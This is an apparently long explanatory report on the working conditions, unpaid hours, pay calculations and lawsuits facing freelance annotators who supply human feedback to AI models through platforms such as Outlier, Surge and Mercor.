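# Working conditions and incentives of freelance annotators who give feedback to AI models

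## Who supplies human feedback to AI models, and how?

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. This makes its answers fluent but does not make them helpful or safe, so developers pay people to judge the answers and then train the model on those judgements. Many of these people are freelance annotators, independent contractors who work by the task or the hour for a platform. The platform is a company that recruits them, hands out the tasks and sells the resulting data to AI developers.

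Much of an annotator's time goes unpaid, and many put up with this because they hope for paid work later. Almost nobody has measured working conditions and labels together, so it is hard to say whether that hope changes the feedback and, through it, the models.

### One label from start to finish

The best-known way to train on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) divides it into four steps. First, people rank a model's answers. Where several people have judged the same answers, the developer combines their rankings. The developer then uses the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that can score any answer. Finally, the developer uses those scores to train the language model.

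Suppose a user asks a chatbot to explain a line from a well-known rap song, and the line contains a slur. The developer has the chatbot produce two answers. Answer A quotes the line in full and explains it. Answer B gives the same explanation but masks the slur with asterisks. An annotator sees both. According to La Nación's *Cómo es trabajar de entrenar y evaluar a una IA*, the general instructions on Outlier, one of the largest platforms, are to read the conversation so far, assess the two responses, decide which is better and justify the choice. Say she picks B. Her choice is a preference label, a record of which answer an annotator judged better.

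Annotators often take a more active part than this. A Spanish mathematician on Outlier told the newspaper that he often writes the prompt, on a topic the project sets, and that at least one of the two answers has to contain an error. He rates each answer on instruction-following, correctness, register and formatting, then chooses the better one.

Another worker may then review the label, and the developer may compare it with labels written by its own staff or with other annotators' choices for the same pair. If three annotators judged the song answers and two preferred B, the developer can record either that B won or that two thirds of the annotators preferred it.

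To turn a pile of such choices into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. Each answer gets a score s, and the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(B beats A) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(A) − s(B)))

If a partly trained reward model scores answer B at 1.5 and answer A at 0.5, the gap is 1 and the formula gives a 73% chance that an annotator will choose B. Equal scores would give 50%, and a gap of 3 would give 95%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people actually made become more probable. The annotator's vote for B was the more likely outcome, so it widens the gap only a little. A vote for A, which had a 27% chance, would have narrowed the gap, with a push about 2.7 times as strong. Mistaken votes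 change the scores in the same way.

In the last step, the language model answers a large number of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. An annotator's choice about a song lyric thus contributes slightly to a general tendency that affects answers to questions the annotator never saw. Some methods are shorter, such as direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model but depends on the labels just as much. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) describes how developers also increasingly have models generate or rank the training examples, so human labels are now one of several sources of training data.

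### Developers, platforms and freelancers

Annotators seldom deal with the AI developer. Bianet, a Turkish news site, describes the platforms they work through as labour middlemen. A few companies come up repeatedly. Scale AI runs Outlier and the older Remotasks, Surge AI runs DataAnnotation, and Mercor recruits under its own name.

These are large businesses. In June 2025 Meta paid €12.4 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired its founder. Before that, Outlier had also helped train models for OpenAI and Google, according to La Nación. Surge took in more than $1 billion in 2024, according to AI Engineer. Mercor began in 2023 as a site that matched overseas software engineers with technology companies, and switched to supplying professionals who could produce training data when AI developers kept asking for them. It raised $750 million in November 2026 at a valuation of $20 billion, according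 to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026).

Applicants usually start with a video interview conducted by an AI system. At Mercor, staff then review the result, and the company claims to accept 1% to 2% of applicants. Those who get in learn little about the project they have joined. The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 of these workers for a feature in The Verge and New York Magazine, published in Chinese by 凤凰网 as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). Projects have code names, and managers refer to the AI developer only as "the client". Workers who find out who the client is may not tell anyone, including colleagues. Some are so afraid of breaching their confidentiality agreements that in public forums they replace the code names with others, such as "Poe" for a project called "Raven".

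Annotators often don't know the purpose of their work either. One man in the feature spent his days marking, to the millisecond, where speakers in one-minute recordings started and stopped talking. He guessed that he was helping a voice assistant converse more naturally, but nobody had told him. This secrecy began before the current wave of professional recruits. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop*, which draws on reporting from 2023 and 2024, describes Kenyan annotators on Remotasks who did not know that Scale AI owned the platform.

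The public, in turn, learns little about the annotators. Chalkidis read the published documentation of six model families from five companies, including GPT, Claude and Gemini. The documents mostly describe what form the feedback takes, with much less on how the developers select and train annotators or how the annotators' backgrounds might influence the data. He found that the recent documents give especially little detail about how the companies collect human feedback. Anyone who wants to connect a particular model's behaviour to its annotators' working conditions therefore has very little information to use.

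### The tasks of 2025 and 2026

Comparing two answers is still a common task for annotators, who also produce safety labels. These labels can mark a prompt or an answer as harmful or acceptable, or record a failure that somebody provoked on purpose. Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025) reports that annotators check competing answers for harm as well as accuracy and tone, and that platforms sell "red teaming", in which people simulate attacks on a model to find its weaknesses.

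Outside safety work, developers also use adversarial prompts to collect training material on problems their models still get wrong. Platforms ask annotators for "stumpers", requests that make a model fail. A model that can pass an advanced physics exam may still tell a traveller to change between two railway lines that never meet, but annotators need time and some ingenuity to find such gaps.

The biggest change is the rise of the rubric, a written list of criteria by which a person or a model grades an answer. In 凤凰网, Dzieza attributes the demand for rubrics to the difficulty of checking some work automatically. Code either runs or it doesn't, and models learned to program well by trial and error against automatic tests. A financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy has no such test, so AI companies pay professionals to write rubrics for this kind of work.

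For example, a lawyer's rubric for a memo might award three points for naming the correct filing deadline and two for citing the controlling statute, and deduct two for citing any case that does not exist. An answer with the right deadline, no statute and one nonexistent case would score one point out of five. A model can apply the rubric to thousands of answers, and the totals can be used as a training signal, much as a reward model's scores are. The model would then repeat any mistake in the rubric each time it graded an answer.

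The work on each rubric is divided among several people. Some write the criteria, some grade the criteria, and others use them to judge a chatbot's answers or to write an ideal answer, which the trade calls a golden output. Mercor's contractors grade attempts at tasks such as writing a financial memo or a legal brief, according to Fortune (2026). Cardiologists on Outlier invent complicated heart cases, review the reports a model writes about them and rank its responses, according to Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026), which draws on an essay by Julián Posada, a researcher at Yale. In the most elaborate projects, teams of lawyers, bankers or consultants act out a fictional company and produce a hundred or more emails, minutes and forecasts, so that a second team can write problems set in that company.

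### How many people do this work

Nobody has an independent count of the people who give feedback to AI models. Most available figures come from the platforms, which have an incentive to impress customers and do not all count the same thing.

| Who | Figure | Date | Origin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outlier | More than 900,000 registered "experts" in 52 countries | October 2026 | Platform's own, in La Nación |
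| Scale AI | More than 700,000 people with degrees | 2026 | Company's own, in 凤凰网 |
| Surge | More than 1 million contractors | 2025 | Founder's estimate, in AI Engineer |
| Mercor | About 30,000 professionals at work in a week | 2026 | Company's own, in 凤凰网 |
| Mercor | 30,000 contractors hired, 80% of them based in the US | 2025 | Company's own, in Fortune |
| All platforms, US only | Nearly 200,000 people with earnings | 2024 | Estimate by Oxford Economics |

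The last row comes closest to an outside estimate, and it adjusts for people who work on several platforms at once. But it is based partly on data from Scale AI, which commissioned the study, as The National's *An Oxford Economics report says that AI data annotators* (2025) notes.

Mercor claims more than 5 million experts on an undated page of its website. The 30,000 people who work for it in a given week are well under 1% of that number. The two figures may be from different months, and "expert" may mean little more than someone with a profile on file. Even so, most of the people Mercor counts are not working for it at any given moment.

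Oxford Economics surveyed 914 annotators in the United States, all of them on Outlier. Of these, 84% had at least a bachelor's degree, twice the share in the American workforce, and 58% were women. The median age fell between 35 and 44, and 94% had other professional or academic activities. La Nación reports on a study of Outlier contributors in Europe by the Paris research group DiPLab and the technical team Reversing.Works. Most of the 35 contributors, in 12 countries, were under 30 and nearly all had degrees, but many relied on Outlier for between 70% and 100% of their income. The sample is too small to represent Europe, but the finding that annotation is a sideline for Americans may not apply elsewhere.

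Neither sample includes the Philippines or East Africa, where pay looks quite different. Posada reports in Infobae that Outlier advertises up to $180 an hour for doctors in the United States, up to $12.50 for work in Swahili in Tanzania and up to $7.50 for work in Tagalog in the Philippines. For the top of the market, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* cites a Bloomberg report of $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney. These figures are advertised maximums and exclude unpaid hours.

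### What an annotator's judgement is for

Coyne argues that whether an annotator's careful, honest judgement makes a good label depends on what the developer wants it for, and that developers rarely make this clear. He distinguishes three accounts of the annotator's role. In the extension account, annotators stand in for the designers and apply the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to judge. In the evidence account, their judgements are independent information about a fact or about what a community believes. In the authority account, annotators have some right to settle how the system should behave, because they represent the public.

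In the song lyric example, suppose the developer's guidelines say that slurs should always be masked. The annotator believes most people would not mind seeing the line in full, but she thinks a chatbot with millions of users should not repeat the word. If her job is to extend the designers' judgement, the honest label is B, whatever she or anyone else thinks. If the developer wants evidence of community standards, the honest label is A. If she has the authority to use her own judgement, it is B again, this time because of her own opinion. If the developer reversed its guidelines, only the first of these labels would change.

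All three accounts appear in practice. Coyne finds extension stated outright in OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences" and selected annotators whose judgements agreed with their own. In a paper from the same year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, which Coyne reads as a search for evidence. Authority is the most demanding account. Coyne thinks a single annotator has no authority; the group must be a random or representative sample of the population, and the developer must accept being bound by the group's judgement. A workforce in which 84% hold degrees, recruited through interviews and screening tests, would have trouble meeting the first condition.

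Coyne advises separating the questions and treating each differently. Matters of style can follow the designers' taste, judging factual accuracy requires people who know the subject, and the case for a representative panel is strongest for political controversies. Instructions that ask only for "helpful, truthful, and harmless" answers leave each annotator to guess which role she has. Coyne conjectures that this may partly explain why annotators disagree so often, and he calls for experiments.

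What counts as an error also depends on this distinction. If a reviewer checks the song label against the developer's guidelines, an annotator who chose A has made a mistake, and it may count against her even if she was right about what most people think.

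## How much of the work is unpaid, and is that lawful?

Platforms pay freelance annotators for finished tasks, or for the time a clock records while a task is open. Annotators also work unpaid hours, but nobody knows how many across the industry. The best available evidence is a survey by a union and a campaign group, rough estimates workers gave to journalists, and lawsuits. One lawsuit has led to a $12.5 million settlement, but no known court ruling decides whether the platforms owed annotators pay for the unpaid hours.

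### Where the unpaid hours come from

Applicants spend time on interviews and tests before they can earn anything. According to Bianet, the AI avatars that interview them score pacing and enunciation as well as the content of the answers, and people trade advice on Reddit about how to pass. Mercor's claimed acceptance rate implies that 50 to 100 people apply for each one accepted. Particular projects also have their own qualification tests. In *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the American union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, a worker with experience of several platforms, including Outlier, said that you can pass an unpaid test, qualify for the project and then never receive any work from it.

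Each project has its own rules, so each requires its own training. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a man in Brighton, whom it calls John, who joined Outlier in December 2024. Outlier did not pay him for training time, and he once spent two hours preparing for a project that never happened. Some of Outlier's British job advertisements state that lower rates may apply during onboarding, but one of these did not mention that the rate may be zero.

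Milagros Miceli, a sociologist at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, told AlgorithmWatch that companies present training as a qualification that benefits the worker, even though most of it is useless outside the project. A rater in Ohio described another way to avoid paying for training, telling AWU-CWA and TechEquity that employers "suggest" it instead of requiring it.

Annotators are also not paid while they wait for tasks, so the platform can afford to sign up far more people than it needs, and no task stays unclaimed for long. A communications specialist whom Bianet calls Victoria suspected that this was why the workforce on her project had tripled. Tasks began to disappear within seconds. She had been billing 20 hours a week, but in her last two weeks she billed only three hours in total and was not paid for the hours she spent refreshing the page.

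Annotators can choose their own hours only when tasks are available. An Outlier worker in Portugal told AlgorithmWatch that emails announcing new tasks arrived at one in the morning, and that the tasks were all gone by the time the worker woke up. Thomas Le Bonniec, who studied Outlier for two years for the research group DiPLab, said in The Straits Times' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance* that "you work when the platform wants you to and there are tasks available."

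Instructions also change while a project is running. A fact-checker in Florida told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that three or four revisions in quick succession had taken up hundreds of hours of workers' time, some of it unpaid. Annotators can either read the new version unpaid before opening a task, or read it with the task open and risk running out of time. On Victoria's project, people worried that they would lose their place if they missed a single midnight update.

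Time limits can turn paid work into unpaid work. AlgorithmWatch reports that Outlier shows annotators a running timer, which they have to pause even to go to the toilet. When the allotted time is up, they can abandon the task or continue at a reduced rate. Some projects have a second limit, and annotators who pass it get no pay for the task.

Suppose a task pays $25 for the first hour and $10 an hour for up to 30 minutes more. An annotator who finishes in 90 minutes earns $30, or $20 an hour, but one who takes 91 minutes earns nothing. One American teacher with a doctorate told AlgorithmWatch about spending two hours on a document in which the system had flagged two problems. The teacher fixed one but could not find the other, and was running out of time to be paid at all. Some projects pay only if the annotator gets the model to fail before the time runs out.

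The time limits sometimes have little to do with how long a task takes. A Telus worker who checks YouTube videos for rule violations told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the limit might be five minutes for a three-hour video. If the check takes ten minutes, the worker is paid for five.

A platform may reject finished work or withhold money that an annotator has already earned. Platforms often do not explain rejections, so workers cannot tell how to avoid the next one. Outlier's terms allow it to delay or suspend payments during an investigation, and to close an account immediately, without notice and for any reason. Posada reports in Infobae that the passage on closing accounts appeared word for word in Remotasks' 2021 terms.

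An annotator in India told AlgorithmWatch that they had compared pairs of model answers for Outlier for about five hours a day over three days and earned some $20 to $30. While waiting for the money, the annotator got an email saying that the account was suspended for a breach of policy, and received none of the money. Outlier did not answer AlgorithmWatch's specific questions, so its side of this case is unknown.

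Payout thresholds can have a similar effect on people with very low earnings. Hive, an image-labelling platform, paid out only to workers who earned at least $5 a week. A Venezuelan teacher whom Posada interviewed fell below that amount in early 2021, when the best-paid type of task disappeared.

### What the unpaid hours do to the hourly rate

An annotator's effective hourly rate is the advertised rate multiplied by the share of her hours that the platform pays for:

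effective rate = advertised rate × paid hours / (paid hours + unpaid hours)

In this invented example, an annotator joins a project that advertises $25 an hour. In her first week she spends 5 unpaid hours on training, 4 unpaid hours waiting for tasks, and 10 hours on paid work. She earns $250 for 19 hours, or about $13 an hour.

A longer project would raise this figure, because she trains only once. If the next three weeks each bring 10 paid hours and 4 hours of waiting, she earns $1,000 for 61 hours over the month, or about $16.40 an hour. If the project instead ends after five hours of training and two paid hours, she earns about $7 an hour, and if it never starts, she earns nothing for the training. The advertised rate is $25 in every case, so it is little help in predicting her earnings unless she also knows how long the project will last, which annotators rarely know in advance.

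Platforms can also lower the hourly rate. Infobae reports that one designer who labelled videos for Meta earned $21 an hour until her project ended. A few days later, the same work reappeared under another name at $16. At that rate, the first week in the example would pay $8.42 an hour.

### What the survey measured

For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, TechEquity and the Alphabet Workers Union (part of the Communications Workers of America) surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each. They tested the questionnaire on union members, then shared it on social media and through workers' networks. People chose whether to respond, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to do so, so the survey's percentages may not hold for the whole industry.

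Most respondents were not freelance annotators as this report defines them. The survey report gives the share of independent contractors as 19% in a table and 23% in its text, so there were probably between 30 and 37 of them. The rest were employees of firms such as Telus and GlobalLogic, which supply raters to Google, or of staffing agencies further down the subcontracting chain. The sample also includes content moderators and people who rate search results, not just people who give feedback to language models.

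The survey's best-known figure is a median wage of $15 an hour. Part-time employees, the largest group, had a median of $14.60, while independent contractors reported $20.50, about the same as full-time employees. But 56% of the contractors were not paid for training, compared with 10% of the full-time employees, so similar hourly rates could produce quite different incomes.

Sixty-six percent of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers with no task available, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% were paid for this time. The median respondent had 29 paid hours a week. At $15 an hour, three unpaid hours of waiting would lower that person's effective rate to $13.59, and eight would lower it to $11.76. These rates are only illustrative, because the people who waited longest may not have been on median pay.

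Tests were unpaid for 53% of respondents, a higher share than for training. Nearly a third had been through a suspension, and 88% of those earned nothing while it lasted. Only 22 respondents had ever worked out their hourly pay with waiting time included, and 73% of them (about 16 people) believed they had earned less than the minimum wage for some period. People who already suspect underpayment are more likely to do this calculation, so the 73% figure shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

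### What individual Outlier workers earned

AlgorithmWatch's evidence is closer to the freelance work that trains chatbots. Its reporters, Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers, contacted more than 200 data workers on four continents and held over 50 in-depth interviews with contractors for Outlier and its competitors. Nearly all the workers they spoke to wrote prompts for language models or judged the answers.

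John's is the only individual case with separate figures for paid and unpaid hours. Over three months he did about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training. At his starting rate of $15 an hour, he would have averaged $11.25 an hour across both, which is below the British minimum wage. His actual average may have been lower, because Outlier paid less for time beyond the limit and this calculation leaves out any time he spent waiting.

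Other workers gave the reporters estimates of their hourly pay that counted all unpaid work. A language worker in Portugal estimated around $4, a worker in the United States less than $5 and one in Germany $7. All three figures are below the national minimum wage. The workers gave these figures from memory, with no time records to check them against, and people who are unhappy with their pay may be more willing to talk to a reporter. Still, the estimates suggest that the gap between advertised and effective pay can be much wider than the survey's medians imply.

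AlgorithmWatch also cites a 2022 study of platform workers in the Global South, who worked an average of 22.7 hours a week and were unpaid for 7.8 of those hours. That is 34% of their time, compared with 25% in John's case and 47% in the first week of the invented example. The study predates most of the work on chatbots.

Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch but did not answer the reporters' specific questions about wage theft. In The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*, Outlier's parent company, Scale AI, says that contributors know their pay rates before they accept a task and that the rates reflect skills, location and project details. That may well be true of the tasks, but it does not address the hours when annotators have no task to accept, and annotators who know the rate still cannot know whether they will finish before the time limit.

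### Why it matters who counts as a contractor

American wage law protects employees but not independent contractors, whom it treats as businesses selling a service. A business may agree to do some of its preparation unpaid, as a builder does when she prices a job she might not get. If the annotator is an employee, the company owes her at least the minimum wage for the hours that count as work, whatever her contract says. Clarkson Law Firm's *AI Taskers and Trainers* explains that in California she is also entitled to overtime pay, rest breaks and repayment of her expenses. Clarkson has an interest in the outcome because it represents workers suing two of the platforms, but this part of its account is ordinary employment law.

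Calling someone a contractor does not make her one. California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves all three parts of what lawyers call the ABC test:

- The worker is free from the company's control, both in the contract and in practice.
- The work lies outside the company's usual business.
- The worker has an independent trade or business of the same kind.

An annotator counts as an employee if the platform fails any one part of the test. The first part, control, would be the most contested. Outlier's terms promise no work and require none, and its annotators decide when to log in, but the timers, screen monitoring and fixed rates are evidence of control. The second part looks harder for a platform to satisfy, since annotation is what it sells. The third might depend on the person. A lawyer with her own practice is in business for herself and a student is not,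 although grading a chatbot's memos may not be the same trade as practising law. King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, a page on which another law firm looks for clients among such workers, describes the first two parts as difficult for companies like Scale.

Federal law uses a looser test, based on whether the worker depends economically on the company or really runs her own business. Federal courts also generally divide a week's pay by all the hours worked, including unpaid ones, and compare the result with the federal minimum of $7.25. The annotator in the invented example earned about $13 an hour for her 19 hours, so she would have no federal minimum-wage claim even as an employee. Under Armenta v. Osmose, a 2005 state appeal court decision, California does not allow this averaging. If all nine unpaid hours counted as work, she would be owed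 the 2026 state minimum of $16.90 for each of them, or $152.10, regardless of her pay for the other ten.

Even an annotator classed as an employee would have to show that the unpaid hours counted as work. American courts count waiting time if the worker was "engaged to wait", but not if they were "waiting to be engaged". An annotator who can cook dinner until a notification arrives has a weak claim. Victoria, who had to keep refreshing the page because tasks vanished in seconds, might have a better one. Time spent on interviews and tests before being hired is probably the hardest to claim for.

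### The lawsuits in the United States

McKinney v. Scale AI is the case that has gone furthest. Steve McKinney, a Californian who worked for Outlier, filed it in San Francisco in December 2024. He alleged that the company promised him $25 an hour but paid him a fraction of that, and that it removed workers from its Slack channels for asking about pay, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Surge AI is latest San Francisco startup accused of misclassifying its workers* (2025). Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025) reports that the complaint describes a system that automatically cut or refused pay for projects that ran past their time limits.

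Scale AI and its co-defendants, including the staffing firm HireArt, agreed in 2026 to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included unpaid queue time, according to Bianet. The money is for people who did this work while living in California between 10 December 2020 and 28 February 2026. The defendants deny breaking the law and maintain that the workers were contractors.

The court gave the settlement preliminary approval and set a final hearing for 30 October 2026. As of 17 November, the judge had not ruled, according to Infobae. Lawyers may receive up to about $4.2 million in fees, which would leave roughly $8.3 million before other costs. Because the parties settled, the court has not decided whether annotators are employees, and other platforms have no precedent to follow. The money also does not reach people like John in Brighton or the annotator in India.

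Chloe Agape's suit against Scale AI and HireArt suggests that employees may also go unpaid for some of their work. According to Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit*, Agape started as a contractor in November 2023, became an hourly employee and then moved to a salary, doing similar work throughout. She alleges that the software that tracked her hours missed meetings and phone calls, and that the company discouraged her from recording overtime. Scale's spokesperson said that its teams work hard to ensure fair pay and that the company would defend itself against inaccurate claims.

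Agape filed her complaint on 9 May 2025, the same day the federal Department of Labor dropped an investigation into Scale AI, HireArt and the freelancing company Upwork. The investigation had been running since at least August 2024. Gazetteer SF links the decision to the Trump administration's looser enforcement on contract work. The department made no ruling, so the investigation is not evidence for either side.

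Later that month, Clarkson filed a second proposed class action, against Surge AI. The plaintiff, Dominique DonJuan Cavalier II, alleges that training was unpaid and that nearly impossible time limits reduced his pay. Surge did not respond to the Los Angeles Times. In 2026, Bianet described the claims as still open.

The suit against Mercor concerns better-paid people. *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says* (Koo, 2026) reports the allegation that Mercor classified more than 30,000 workers as contractors to avoid paying payroll taxes and benefits. The plaintiff, White, filed the case in a federal court in Texas in May 2026. Infobae reports that the complaint also alleges that Mercor sets the rates, controls the hours, monitors workers' screens and deducted hours before paying. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are customers of Mercor but not parties to the case.

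Mercor first responded in June by asking the judge to send the dispute to arbitration (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*). On 12 November the court issued an order on that request and on a motion to dismiss, but the order's text was still not public four days later.

This kind of order matters especially for claims over unpaid time. Mercor wants individual arbitration, in which each worker brings a separate claim before a private arbitrator. Hardly any lawyer would take on a single claim for $152.10, but a class action combining thousands of them is worth a lawyer's time and gives a platform reason to settle.

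In July 2026, plaintiffs in a proposed class action in a California federal court accused an AI training company of misclassifying thousands of college students and others while controlling their assignments, pay and methods (Morse, 2026, *AI Training Platform Misclassifies College Workers, Suit Says*).

### Europe and the international rules

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, set a deadline of 2 December 2026 for member states to write its rules into national law. If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls the work, national law must presume that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. This protects workers less than California's test does, because they must first show signs of control and each country keeps its own definition of employment. The directive covers work done entirely online and work done inside the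 EU for platforms based elsewhere, so a language specialist in Portugal could use it against an American company.

It doesn't set a minimum wage or require anyone to pay for waiting. Workers who win employee status would still depend on their country's rules about which hours count. It also protects freelancers who really are self-employed. When automated systems play a part in the decision, the platform must give written reasons for refusing to pay for work or suspending an account, and a human must decide whether to suspend or close the account. The annotator in India whose $20 to $30 disappeared would have had a right to written reasons if they had worked in the EU.

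On 27 October 2026 the campaign group noyb filed five privacy complaints about Outlier in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria, and asked the regulators to examine how the platform assigns tasks and monitors people. Scale AI rejected the complaints as unfounded. In *Sfruttati e sorvegliati*, Ciraolo (2026) describes a report published around the same time, which accuses Outlier of attracting people with false promises of flexible, well-paid work and then underpaying them. Neither the complaints nor the report is a finding by a court or regulator.

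The directive does not apply in Britain, but the Supreme Court there has ruled on waiting time for another kind of platform. In 2021 it held that Uber's drivers were "workers", a category between employee and self-employed that carries a right to the minimum wage, and that they were working whenever they were in their licensed area with the app on and ready to accept trips. An annotator waiting for tasks could try the same argument, though it would be weaker if she had other platforms open at the time.

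The International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for labour standards, has been working on the first international convention on platform work. Delegates at its 2025 conference chose a binding convention with an accompanying recommendation, and the final decision was on the agenda for June 2026. A convention binds only the countries that ratify it, and the United States, where the largest annotation platforms are based, has ratified very few of the organisation's conventions.

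## Why do people work unpaid in the hope of paid work?

Annotators who have done one unpaid training session know that the platform will not pay for all of their time. Many still go on to the next project, hoping it will bring enough paid work to make up for the unpaid hours. Whether this is sensible depends on how likely the paid work is, and annotators have almost no way of finding that out.

### Hope labour, venture labour and speculative work

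Kathleen Kuehn and Thomas Corrigan introduced the term "hope labour" in 2013 for unpaid online work done in the "hope that future employment opportunities may follow". In *Invisible Labor*, Lange, Gibson and colleagues (2025) quote this phrase and describe hope labour as rife among volunteer programmers. A person is doing hope labour if, for example, she writes match reports for a football website for free because an editor might notice her and hire her. The term also covers badly paid work.

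The term "venture labour" comes from Gina Neff's 2012 book on people who worked for internet companies in the late 1990s. They were employees, but they treated their work as an investment in their futures and talked about it as entrepreneurs would. Neff argued that companies had shifted economic risk onto individuals, who responded by betting on themselves instead of on their employers. These workers were counting on their experience being valuable later, but unlike the football writer they earned a wage in the meantime.

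Speculative work is a test or sample that someone produces for a particular buyer with no promise of payment. For example, a designer draws a logo for a client who will pay only if he likes it. The designer knows who might pay her and for what, whereas an unpaid football writer's reward could come from anyone.

An unpaid qualification test is mostly speculative work, since it is for one project on one platform. But a designer who draws a logo on speculation is paid if the client likes it, whereas an annotator can pass the test and still get no tasks. An annotator who then keeps reading revised instructions and checking the page for tasks is doing hope labour.

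Venture labour fits less well, although some annotators do think of the work as an investment. Axios' *New gig alert* (2025) describes workers who are betting that training AI may be the only way to stay relevant as automation spreads. For this to pay off, they need to be able to show a later employer what they have done. Volunteer programmers can do this, at least in part, because sites such as GitHub keep a public record of who wrote which piece of code. (Even there, Lange and colleagues cite research which found that half of the labour in such projects gets too little acknowledgement.)

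Annotators seldom have a record of past work to show. Dzieza's feature on these workers quotes a Mercor agreement that lets contractors say little more than that they were "providing expertise in XYZ domain to improve models for a top AI lab". *'Ghostcrafting AI'* (Rahman and Sultana, 2025), a study of platform workers in Bangladesh, found that clients and platforms forbid workers to show finished work in their portfolios and sometimes threaten legal action against those who claim credit for it.

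Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the data industry since the mid-2010s, told Dzieza that this silence holds down pay, because raters can't demand what they are worth without proof of their past work. In his view, their only power is "to keep going, to get back in line". So most annotators can realistically hope only for another annotation project, often on the same platform.

Even paid work may not last. Dzieza spoke to a man with a master's degree in linguistics who had written three or four rubrics a week for a year, on questions that the model could not answer. Late in 2025 the model began to find the right papers no matter how obscure his question was, and he was lucky to finish one rubric a week. The project ended, and five months later he was still out of work.

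### An unpaid test as a bet

Suppose an annotator could earn $15 an hour elsewhere, and a platform asks her to take an unpaid test that lasts five hours. The test costs her $75 in lost wages. If she gets onto the project, she will have 30 hours of work at $30 an hour. She could have spent those 30 hours earning $15, so her gain is the difference, which comes to $450. The test is worth taking if

chance of getting the work × hours of work × (project rate − outside wage) > hours of testing × outside wage

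At a 20% chance, the left side is $90, and she gains $15 on average by taking the test. At a 5% chance, it is $22.50, and she loses $52.50 on average. She breaks even at one chance in six. An applicant who believes her chance is 20% when it is 5% will take a test she should skip, and she can't discover her mistake from the test itself.

The length of the project and the applicant's other options matter just as much. In each row of this table, the test takes five hours and the project pays $30 an hour.

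| Chance | Hours of paid work | Outside wage | Cost of the test | Expected gain | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 30 | $15 | $75 | $90 | +$15 |
| 5% | 30 | $15 | $75 | $22.50 | −$52.50 |
| 20% | 6 | $15 | $75 | $18 | −$57 |
| 5% | 30 | $5 | $25 | $37.50 | +$12.50 |

If the client cancels after six hours, someone with a 20% chance of passing the test loses heavily on average by taking it, and even someone certain to pass barely gains. But for a person who could earn only $5 an hour elsewhere, the test is worth taking at a 5% chance. A platform can therefore fill its unpaid tests with people who fully understand the odds, if their alternatives are bad enough.

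These are averages, and an applicant with rent due may not be able to wait for her results to even out. At a 20% chance of passing each test, about one person in three will fail five in a row, after 25 hours of unpaid work. The calculation also leaves out any later projects that passing one test may make her eligible for. The paid hours on those projects would count too, but she would have to guess how many there will be.

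Once an annotator has spent five hours on a test, she can't get them back, so she only has to decide whether to wait a little longer for work. Waiting may well be sensible, even if taking the test was a bad bet. A screenwriter whom Dzieza calls Mimi heard for five weeks that a project was about to start. She had already got through the selection, so waiting another day took little effort compared with applying somewhere else from the beginning.

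### Why applicants can't work out their chances

Mercor claims to accept 1% to 2% of applicants. If that rate applied to the project in the example, the expected gain from applying would be $4.50 to $9, which would justify 18 to 36 minutes of unpaid effort for someone who could earn $15 an hour elsewhere. A short interview might be worth the time, but a five-hour test would not.

However, the figure is an average across Mercor's worldwide pool, and applicants' chances vary. A cardiologist who applies in a week when an AI developer wants heart cases has a much better chance than a copywriter. The figure also doesn't measure how many accepted applicants go on to get work, or how much work they get.

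Applicants' success varies widely. Katya, a former freelance journalist in Dzieza's feature, applied for dozens of jobs and got three, a ratio of at most one in eight, which Dzieza calls "not unusual". Bianet found people with doctorates and experienced AI workers on Reddit who had never got a Mercor contract and could see no pattern in who did.

Applicants probably become too optimistic because of what they hear from other people. Mercor pays several hundred dollars for a successful referral, and some contractors have promoted the company so aggressively that several Reddit forums have banned any mention of it. Complaints are harder to find. Mercor's representatives moderate the company's own forum and, according to Dzieza, quickly deleted critical posts there until workers set up two unofficial forums. Confidentiality agreements also make it risky for workers to discuss a particular project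 with each other.

The number of advertisements doesn't show how much work is available either. *From Double to Triple Burden* (Mushro, 2025) cites an investigation by the news organisation Africa Uncensored into Mindrift, another platform. Freelancers in South Africa could find hundreds of thousands of postings for tutors and trainers, but actual work was rare. AI interviews cost a platform very little, so it has no reason to interview only as many people as it needs.

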